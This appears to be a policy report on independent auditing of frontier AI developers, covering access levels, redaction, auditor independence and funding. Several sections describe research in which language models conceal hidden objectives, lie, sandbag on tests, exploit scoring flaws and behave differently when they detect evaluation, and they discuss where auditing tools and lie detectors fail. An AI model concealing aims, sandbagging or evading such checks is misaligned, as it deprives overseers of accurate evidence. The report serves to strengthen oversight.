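Giving up the veto is a real concession, because Anthropic can no longer hide a report's existence or stop METR from stating its overall conclusion. But the company keeps a good deal of control through redaction, as the November assessment showed. If an assessor reaches an alarming conclusion, the developer may still be able to remove the facts that would persuade others.

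METR published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Its usual terms, as its 2026 reports describe them, include:

- It takes no payment from the developer for an independent assessment, although it accepts free use of the developer's models.
- It can disclose whether the developer used its redaction right.
- It can disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information.

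METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they refer to by a codename. Developers need this kind of assurance before they share their files, but it prevents most of METR's staff from checking their colleagues' work on the most sensitive projects.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for what it calls a first phase of embedded evaluations. The four assessors include METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are much less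 demanding. Both descriptions could be accurate, so it is worth checking which promise a developer claims to have kept.

### Checking claims or asking new questions

Embedded evaluators still have to decide what to investigate, and they disagree about how. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. Apollo borrows much of this approach from auditing in other high-stakes industries. An assessor that starts from a definite claim knows what evidence to ask for and when to stop, and can report a result that outsiders understand.

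Cotra, one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, objects that this comes too early. In her personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all of the important questions. She would rather assessors form their own hypotheses and look for evidence in whatever way seems promising, as scientists do.

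If an assessor only checks claims, the developer sets the scope by deciding what to claim. For example, the assessor has nothing to check about the agents a company's engineers use internally if the company has never made claims about them. Apollo's approach would work much better if a law or an industry standard listed the claims every developer had to make. Without such a list, Cotra's approach is likely to find more of what a developer would prefer not to mention. But it depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, and a developer can more easily dismiss an unwelcome result as one team's opinion.

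### How far to take an assessor's word

To address that problem, Cotra proposes that assessors publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could use the evidence to judge difficult questions for themselves. Other developers could copy methods that work, and people could tell tough assessors from friendly ones. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress than a company's employees do, could join the debate about safety standards.

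She thinks the report on OpenAI came fairly close to this ideal, although its authors did not share their prompts or code. The assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of it.

If METR had insisted on publishing everything, Anthropic would probably have shown it less. The report would then have been more transparent but covered less important evidence, and readers might never have learned how close the private estimate was to two. A redacted assessment is better than none if the assessor is good and can say what is missing.

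The value of such an assessment depends on how often the assessor disagrees with developers. Suppose a company's claim has a 50% chance of being sound, and two assessors each endorse every sound claim. The lenient one also endorses 80% of unsound claims, while the strict one endorses 20%. An endorsement from the lenient assessor raises the chance that the claim is sound to about 56%, while one from the strict assessor raises it to about 83%. Readers who can't see the evidence can still look up the assessor's other publications. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate in May and was critical again in October, which makes its agreement on other points more convincing. Whether METR is independent enough of the companies it assesses is a separate question.

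A second assessor or a government institute could also read the full version, compare it with the public one, and state whether the redactions changed the overall picture. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department would receive unredacted audit reports. Voluntary assessments have no such reader unless the developer agrees to one.

On 27 November a committee of the British Parliament sent a letter asking for the unredacted report. Parliamentary committees can formally call for documents, but they have little means of forcing a company based abroad to supply them. But they can accept evidence in confidence. Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so a confidential reading should be possible if Anthropic's only worry is that the missing evidence would speed up its competitors, and if the committee can prevent leaks. The committee would also need expert help, because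 METR's own researchers were unsure what much of that evidence meant.

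## Getting enough access to test a developer's claims

An inspector with a right or an invitation to examine a model may still see only a small part of what its developer knows about it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers. Researchers have since measured how much more they need, and found that deeper access helps a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others.

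### What each kind of access shows and exposes

If a developer claims that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help, the simplest check is to give the model hacking exercises and count how many it solves. This requires access only to the model's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. But a model may fail an exercise because it refused, because a filter blocked its answer or because it didn't know how. Inspectors can tell these causes apart more easily if they can also read the model's written reasoning and test a version without refusals or filters. Sharing that version is riskier than sharing the ordinary one, because criminals would want it too.

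Testers can also miss something a model is able to do if they make too few attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, but an attacker who ran it 10,000 times would expect about 300 successes.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Seeing these probabilities helps inspectors find rare behaviour, because they can tell whether the model nearly chose the right command and need fewer attempts to estimate how often it would choose it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design.

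Activations, the signals inside a model as it runs, can reveal things that its answers don't, such as patterns that tend to appear when the model is lying or holding back. But access to these signals could also help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

Inspectors with access to the weights can train the model further. Training it on a few hacking examples might bring back an ability that safety training had only covered up, and a thief could do the same with a stolen copy. A leak of the weights would be extremely serious, because whoever had them could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. But inspectors don't necessarily need a copy, because they can retrain and examine the model on the developer's servers.

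Inspectors can use training data to check whether the model was trained on hacking manuals or on the test questions. Giving them access could reveal how the developer selects and cleans the data, which competitors would like to know. It might also give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit.

Logs record what happened when nobody was preparing for an inspection, such as whether a model the company uses internally probed other machines. They may also contain customers' conversations and details of the company's security.

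Records such as test reports, meeting minutes and release decisions can show that a developer ran ten tests and published only the best result. They could also be used against the company in court. An assessor without these records may have to take the developer's word. Charnock and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

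Inspectors can interview staff to learn whether they follow the documented procedures, and an employee may mention a file that the inspectors didn't know to ask for. Interviews can also reveal unwritten know-how, which an assessor who works with several developers could unintentionally pass to a competitor.

Inspectors also need enough time to use their access. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or repeat those that went wrong. Three days of access to a model's activations, with no documentation, is therefore less useful than it sounds.

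### When more data can replace deeper access

Developers resist deeper access, so inspectors may have to ask for more queries or more computing power instead. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published a way to test how well extra queries and computing power make up for shallower access, by varying all three together.

The researchers used small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for auditors. Each probe had to answer a question about a model from some information about it. The researchers varied how many queries a probe could use, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, which represented computing power, and how far into the model it could see. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A probe might see only the final answer, the answer and the activations in the last hidden layer, or all of these plus the activations in earlier layers.

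They ran every combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. Where a curve connected deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, an auditor could use either with equal results.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters | Queries and computing power |
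| Detect whether a developer swapped in the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters | Access |
| Detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

The classifiers in the first two tasks were programs that gave a yes or no answer, as a bank's loan software might. The probes measured fairness by estimating the difference between a classifier's average answers for two groups. Deeper access reduced their average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes. The outputs already contain the information needed to measure fairness, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate reliable averages.

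For the other two tasks, the score is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only yes or no answers scored about 0.5 at detecting swapped answers, however many queries or parameters they had. A "yes" looks the same whether the model is answering the auditor's question or another one. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probes were also given the number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the layer closest to the input, which probably keeps more traces of the question the model actually received. The middle layer added almost nothing.

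The result for lies is the most useful for negotiating access. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so 30 times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could sometimes keep all but the last hidden layer private without weakening the audit much.

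More data can therefore replace deeper access only when the outputs contain the information an auditor needs, which they didn't for the swapped answers. For detecting lies, more data can partly replace deeper access, but how much depends on the model. For Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers, though deeper layers also kept helping. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on tests of one model may be too weak for another.

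The high scores were also for the kind of lies the probes had trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. More data often made this slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details of the training examples that didn't apply elsewhere. An inspector can order a model to lie and collect as many examples as necessary, but has no such collection of lies the model tells on its own initiative.

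Even a good lie detector can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If a model lies in 1% of its replies, and a detector catches 90% of the lies but also flags 10% of the honest replies, the detector will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies out of every 10,000 replies. Inspectors would need another way to check the flagged replies, such as comparing them with the developer's records.

The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to real inspections, since two of the three tasks used tiny models and a better-designed probe might achieve more with fewer resources. But Goyal and colleagues' main recommendation doesn't depend on them. They want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. A law that guaranteed access to activations but allowed only 50 queries could leave inspectors worse off than one that allowed many queries but no access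 to activations.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that was harder than lie detection because the auditors didn't know what was wrong with the model. One team trained a language model to score highly in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Four other teams then investigated the model.

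*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how four teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could use the model only through an interface, as a customer would, did not.

The game is good evidence that deeper access can help, but only one team had restricted access, so skill or luck could explain part of the difference. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

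Unlike people, AI agents can replay the game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone solved the game 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

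Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiment gives less support to white-box access. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each attempt, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

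With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals, by using a second AI model to write many different texts for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations beat ordinary chat on some models, but the best tools without access to internals did better.

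Two details help reconcile these results. None of the 13 sets of tools searched the training data, which had been very useful in the earlier game, and the best black-box tools needed more control over the model's input than a chatbot's customers normally have. An inspector who can't get full access might therefore do better to ask for the training data and full control over the input than for activations that nobody on the team can interpret.

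None of the tools worked well on the models that were hardest to audit, and none beat ordinary chat on them by more than about two percentage points. If a future model conceals its aims as well as these did, inspectors may need evidence from outside the model, such as the developer's training records.

### How far each level of audit trusts the developer

Two audits can reach the same conclusion even if one relied much more on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor took on trust. The dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

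| Level | Access | What the auditor has to assume | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to one system, some documents and a few interviews, for weeks or a few months | What the developer says is largely true | Already |
| AAL-2 | Some access to internals, incident and decision records, and interviews across the company, for months | The parts it sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
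| AAL-3 | White-box access to every model and the authority to examine anything, for several years | Its monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware, data and staff by several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Nothing about the developer's honesty | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can find glaring problems, such as a model that readily writes working attack code. An AAL-2 audit can also find carelessness, because the auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check whether staff followed its written procedures. Neither audit is likely to uncover fraud by a company determined to hide it.

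METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which suggests that AAL-2 is now feasible. However, METR was studying the speed of the company's research, not its safety practices as a whole.

Cost is not the main obstacle to the top two levels, because a leading developer could easily afford an audit at any level. Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

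The harder problem is proving that nothing important is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. A company could also train a model without telling the auditors.

Compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its chips, could limit what the company can hide. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its logs account for 70 million of them, any secret training run used at most 2 million. That might rule out training a very large new model, but it would not rule out a dangerous change to an existing model, because such a change takes far less computing power. The auditor would also have to know that the logs are genuine and that the company has no other chips. The techniques for proving this are not ready for use on the largest systems.

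The top two levels also require constant monitoring, because a developer can change a model's filters or give it new tools the day after the auditors finish. Much of the evidence that would convince a sceptic, such as detailed training records, is also what a competitor or foreign government would most like to steal. Brundage and colleagues assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they estimated dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they called both dates uncertain even with that assumption.

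### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company that cheated an official test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of selling diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

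Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in the regulators' own laboratories. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that they were higher than in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted cheating only after the US Environmental Protection Agency and California's air regulator made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. To get that admission, the regulators needed both the road test results and the authority to keep new cars off the market.

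An AI developer could cheat by giving inspectors a different model from the one it uses or sells, or by choosing which answers they see. Even without cheating, the version that testers examined may differ a good deal from the one customers get, because developers often keep changing a model in the weeks before release. For an AAL-2 audit, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to compare the statistical patterns in the two versions' answers. This may reveal a substitution, but researchers don't yet know how reliably it works, or whether it would detect changes to the filters and instructions around a model.

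A language model may also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company intending it. Needham and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in their paper's title, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception in tests.

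Inspectors can try to make their tests more realistic. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog measured how often an AI judge mistook a test transcript for a real one. In tests of whether a model would cheat on coding tasks, the judge made this mistake 4.6% of the time, rising to 32.8% when the program running the tests could use real instructions, tools and code. The judge still recognized the tests about two-thirds of the time. When a scenario was very dramatic or implausible, the judge could recognize the test from the task itself.

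Inspectors who want realistic tests therefore need ordinary working materials from the developer, even if they plan to look only at outputs. Logs of normal use are probably the most realistic evidence they can get, since they show what the model did when nobody was testing it.

Some models might also sandbag, or hide what they can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could catch this. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team, with 160 person-hours and access to the models' internals, caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly flagged all of the other three models.

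The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. That made it better evidence of what a model could do than of whether the model had hidden it. An inspector deciding whether a model is safe to release mainly needs to know what it can do, so this is a strong argument for letting inspectors train the models they test.

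The first team had built its models to fool the testers, so sandbagging that arises by accident may be easier to spot. But inspectors can't assume that every developer is honest. The result also shows that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Developers have reason to worry about theft. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. An inspector's laptop would attract thieves, particularly if it held material from several developers. Most of the proposed protections come from other industries, and different ones suit different kinds of evidence.

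A reading room on the developer's premises works well for records and training data. Inspectors use the company's computers, on accounts that expire automatically and show only what the inspectors need, and take no copies. The same arrangement can give them white-box access to a model without letting the weights leave the building. Its main weakness is that the developer may be able to watch what inspectors read and which tests they run. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that prevent this monitoring.

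Restricted teams are suited to reviewing the most sensitive information, such as the design of an unreleased model. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members can read the other side's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A developer could likewise let two named assessors read everything and share only their conclusions with their colleagues. It could also divide its secrets among several assessors so that none of them could reconstruct the whole system. In both cases, fewer people can catch an assessor's mistake.

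Cryptography could help inspectors detect swapped models. When releasing a model, a developer could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anybody altered them. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the model in a later test has the same fingerprint, its weights are the same. But somebody still has to confirm that customers are using that model, and the fingerprint would not cover the filters around it unless the developer included them.

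A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the registered fingerprint, while keeping the weights secret. The calculations still take too much computing power for practical use at scale.

Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip, can hide a model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

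Reading rooms and restricted teams are already available and resolve most objections to showing inspectors documents, training data or a model's internals. A company that refuses access should therefore have to say which secret it is protecting and why neither arrangement would protect it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation for such disputes, so that an argument about one file doesn't hold up the whole audit. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company, as other kinds of auditors already do. A developer that withheld the records of a safety test might then not get a clean report, even if the auditors found nothing wrong in the files they could see.

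## Keeping inspectors and auditors independent and competent

An auditor that wants a developer's business again next year has a reason to decide that a file the developer refused to hand over didn't matter, because counting the refusal against the developer will annoy it. Auditors also need enough skill to know which missing files matter, and many of the people with that skill have worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one.

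### Four ties to the developer

A developer that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one. It doesn't have to ask for a favorable report, because assessors can guess that writing one will help them get hired again.

Being paid by the developers they assess further weakens assessors' independence, particularly when they have few clients. An accounting firm paid equally by 200 clients loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while an assessor paid equally by four AI developers loses 25%.

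METR avoids the problem by taking no payment from developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should generally charge a fair market rate so that their field can grow into an established industry. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result, accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but the prospect of another contract could still influence an assessor.

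Inspections can suffer when staff move in either direction between inspectorates and the companies they inspect. Inspectors who hope to join a developer later have a reason to be lenient with it, and those who have just left one may be reviewing their friends' work. Former inspectors can also take confidential information to their new employers. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to examine. KPMG then revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

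The last tie to developers is goodwill, which matters even to an assessor that takes no money from them. In its pilot report on four developers, METR explains that it needed good relationships with them, so it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a bigger loss, because a company that came last on safety would have had a strong reason to improve.

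| Assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Can the developer turn it away next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | The developer that hires it | Yes |
| Apollo Research | Usually the developer | Usually the client, at market rates | Yes |
| METR | The developer, by agreeing to let it in | Mostly donors, though developers provide free use of their models | Yes |
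| US and British government institutes | Their governments | Taxpayers | Yes |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Taxpayers | Only by risking a fine |

Staff can move between a developer and any of these bodies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's state pollution regulator.

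Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier plants had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three different seasons and measure the pollution in its air and waste water. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all of the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

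The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
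4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some of those auditors' readings. The auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

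Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. They still weren't completely honest, since 39% of their dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution when a plant hadn't chosen it. So the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest firms. Similarly, an AI assessor's good record under one set of terms may not reliably predict how it will behave under another.

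About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that gap. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real.

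Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved severe penalties mostly for extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure notice or ordered the plant's power cut off over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed what plants did only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

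The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and backcheckers might eventually have started to collude.

### What would work with only a few developers

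The central pool would be the easiest to apply to AI. Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit with some access to a model's internals costs $1 million or more, so auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord might cost $6 million to $12 million a year. The companies could easily pay that into a fund they don't control. An auditor would then receive the same fee whether or not its report was favorable.

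Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models in depth. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it had room for. If only three assessors were qualified to examine a model and one already sold services to the developer, the draw would be between the other two. The regulator could still take the decision away from the developer, which provides most of the benefit.

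An assigned auditor would also need to stay for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated industries, where an auditor spends a lot of time learning how a client works. Replacing an AI developer's audit team every year makes little sense if each new team needs two or three months to understand the company's systems. Three years might be a reasonable compromise, since auditors who stay much longer may become too friendly with the staff.

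Backchecks could work well for tests of a model. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same saved version and compare the scores. Every test would need clear instructions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important alongside access. Interviews are much harder to repeat because employees will be better prepared the second time they answer a question.

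It would be wrong to pay AI auditors for accuracy in the same way.

The bonus in Gujarat worked because the amount of dust coming from a chimney can be measured correctly. If an AI auditor's pay depended on matching a second team's results, the auditor might stick to simple tests that always give the same score and ignore a strange result that appeared only once.

Having few assessors could also help, because each would have a valuable reputation to protect. A few agencies dominate the American credit rating industry, but that wasn't enough to keep their ratings independent. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

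All of this assumes that the developer can't refuse the auditor. The Gujarat plants were legally required to file an audit, but around 30% of those in the study didn't in any given year. Some of them disputed that the requirement applied to them. A developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it disliked the auditor it was given.

### What the accord means by an independent auditor

Under the White House accord, each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, can replace it, and can hire the auditor's staff the week after an audit.

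Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't establish who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls, agree to a narrow assessment and then report favourably on its own work. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of the work.

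Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it could gain business if developers had to hire accredited firms. The gap Desai describes is still real. Who would set the qualifications is a harder question, because rules based on accounting and cybersecurity might admit Schellman but exclude a small research group that is much better at catching deceptive models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

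Developers can set stricter conditions for themselves. Anthropic rules out evaluators who own its shares and wants evaluators not to depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions still allow commercial ties. One of its chosen evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, makes money by helping customers adopt Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude.

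Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. But American rules generally bar accounting firms from having close business relationships with the companies they audit, even when the firms could easily survive without the money. A similar rule for AI would either exclude Accenture as an auditor or make it choose between auditing Anthropic and being its business partner.

### METR's independence from Anthropic

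In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR lasting access to Anthropic and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle cases brought by American regulators over auditors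 who had become too close to clients, including one who had a romantic relationship.

METR's safeguards mostly concern its funding, which comes mainly from donations. It has a rule against taking developers' money, and it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, which would be an obvious way around that rule. It also gets some money from governments, including support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, which also describe the limits on its access.

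The free use of developers' models is a weak point in these safeguards. METR relies on it for general research as well as assessments, so a developer that disliked a report could damage unrelated work by withdrawing it. Disclosing a friendship warns readers but doesn't make it easier to criticise the friend.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public, including in the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out after Gyges's essay. This is good evidence that METR's friendships don't determine its conclusions. The friendships could still affect smaller choices, such as which question to pursue first or how long to argue over a redaction, and outsiders would find this influence very hard to detect.

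Gyges is also right about staff numbers. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and its website lists 25 technical staff, excluding leadership, to cover every developer it works on. Six people can investigate a particular claim thoroughly, but they can't watch everything a company with thousands of employees does.

The objection that METR lacks authority over Anthropic is the hardest to answer. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis in October, but it can still decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR can inform the public about Anthropic and embarrass the company, but it can't force the company to do anything. Gyges goes further and argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That is less convincing, because Amodei has also called for a federal agency with the power to block releases.

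Legal authority doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks, even though the banks could neither hire nor dismiss them. This is known as capture, when inspectors come to serve the interests of those they inspect. Moving examiners to a different company every few years can help, but there are few AI companies to move them between.

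### Staff, budgets and pay

Independent inspectors are of little use if they can't understand the evidence. Public bodies have to recruit from the same small group of specialists that developers hire from, but have far less money to do so.

| Organisation | Size or budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety | A little over €4,000 a month at the bottom of the scale for contract specialists, before allowances |
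| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year for technical staff (2025) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million in the 2024 budget year, under its former name | Most federal salaries capped at about $195,000 a year (2025) |
| OpenAI | About $7 billion spent on computing in 2024, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | $555,000 a year plus shares, advertised in December 2025 for its head of preparedness |

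The head of preparedness leads OpenAI's work on dangerous model abilities, so the job requires much the same knowledge as a senior inspector's. The salary alone is nearly three times the cap on American federal pay. Some people will accept lower pay to work in the public interest, particularly for a few years, but an inspectorate that relies on this will keep losing experienced staff.

OpenAI's computing bill for 2024 was roughly 80 times the British institute's annual budget. An inspector doesn't need to match that spending, because testing a model costs far less than training one, but testing has become expensive. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI in August used about $400,000 worth of its models in six days. The American centre's entire 2024 budget would have paid for that much model use in 25 investigations, without covering any salaries.

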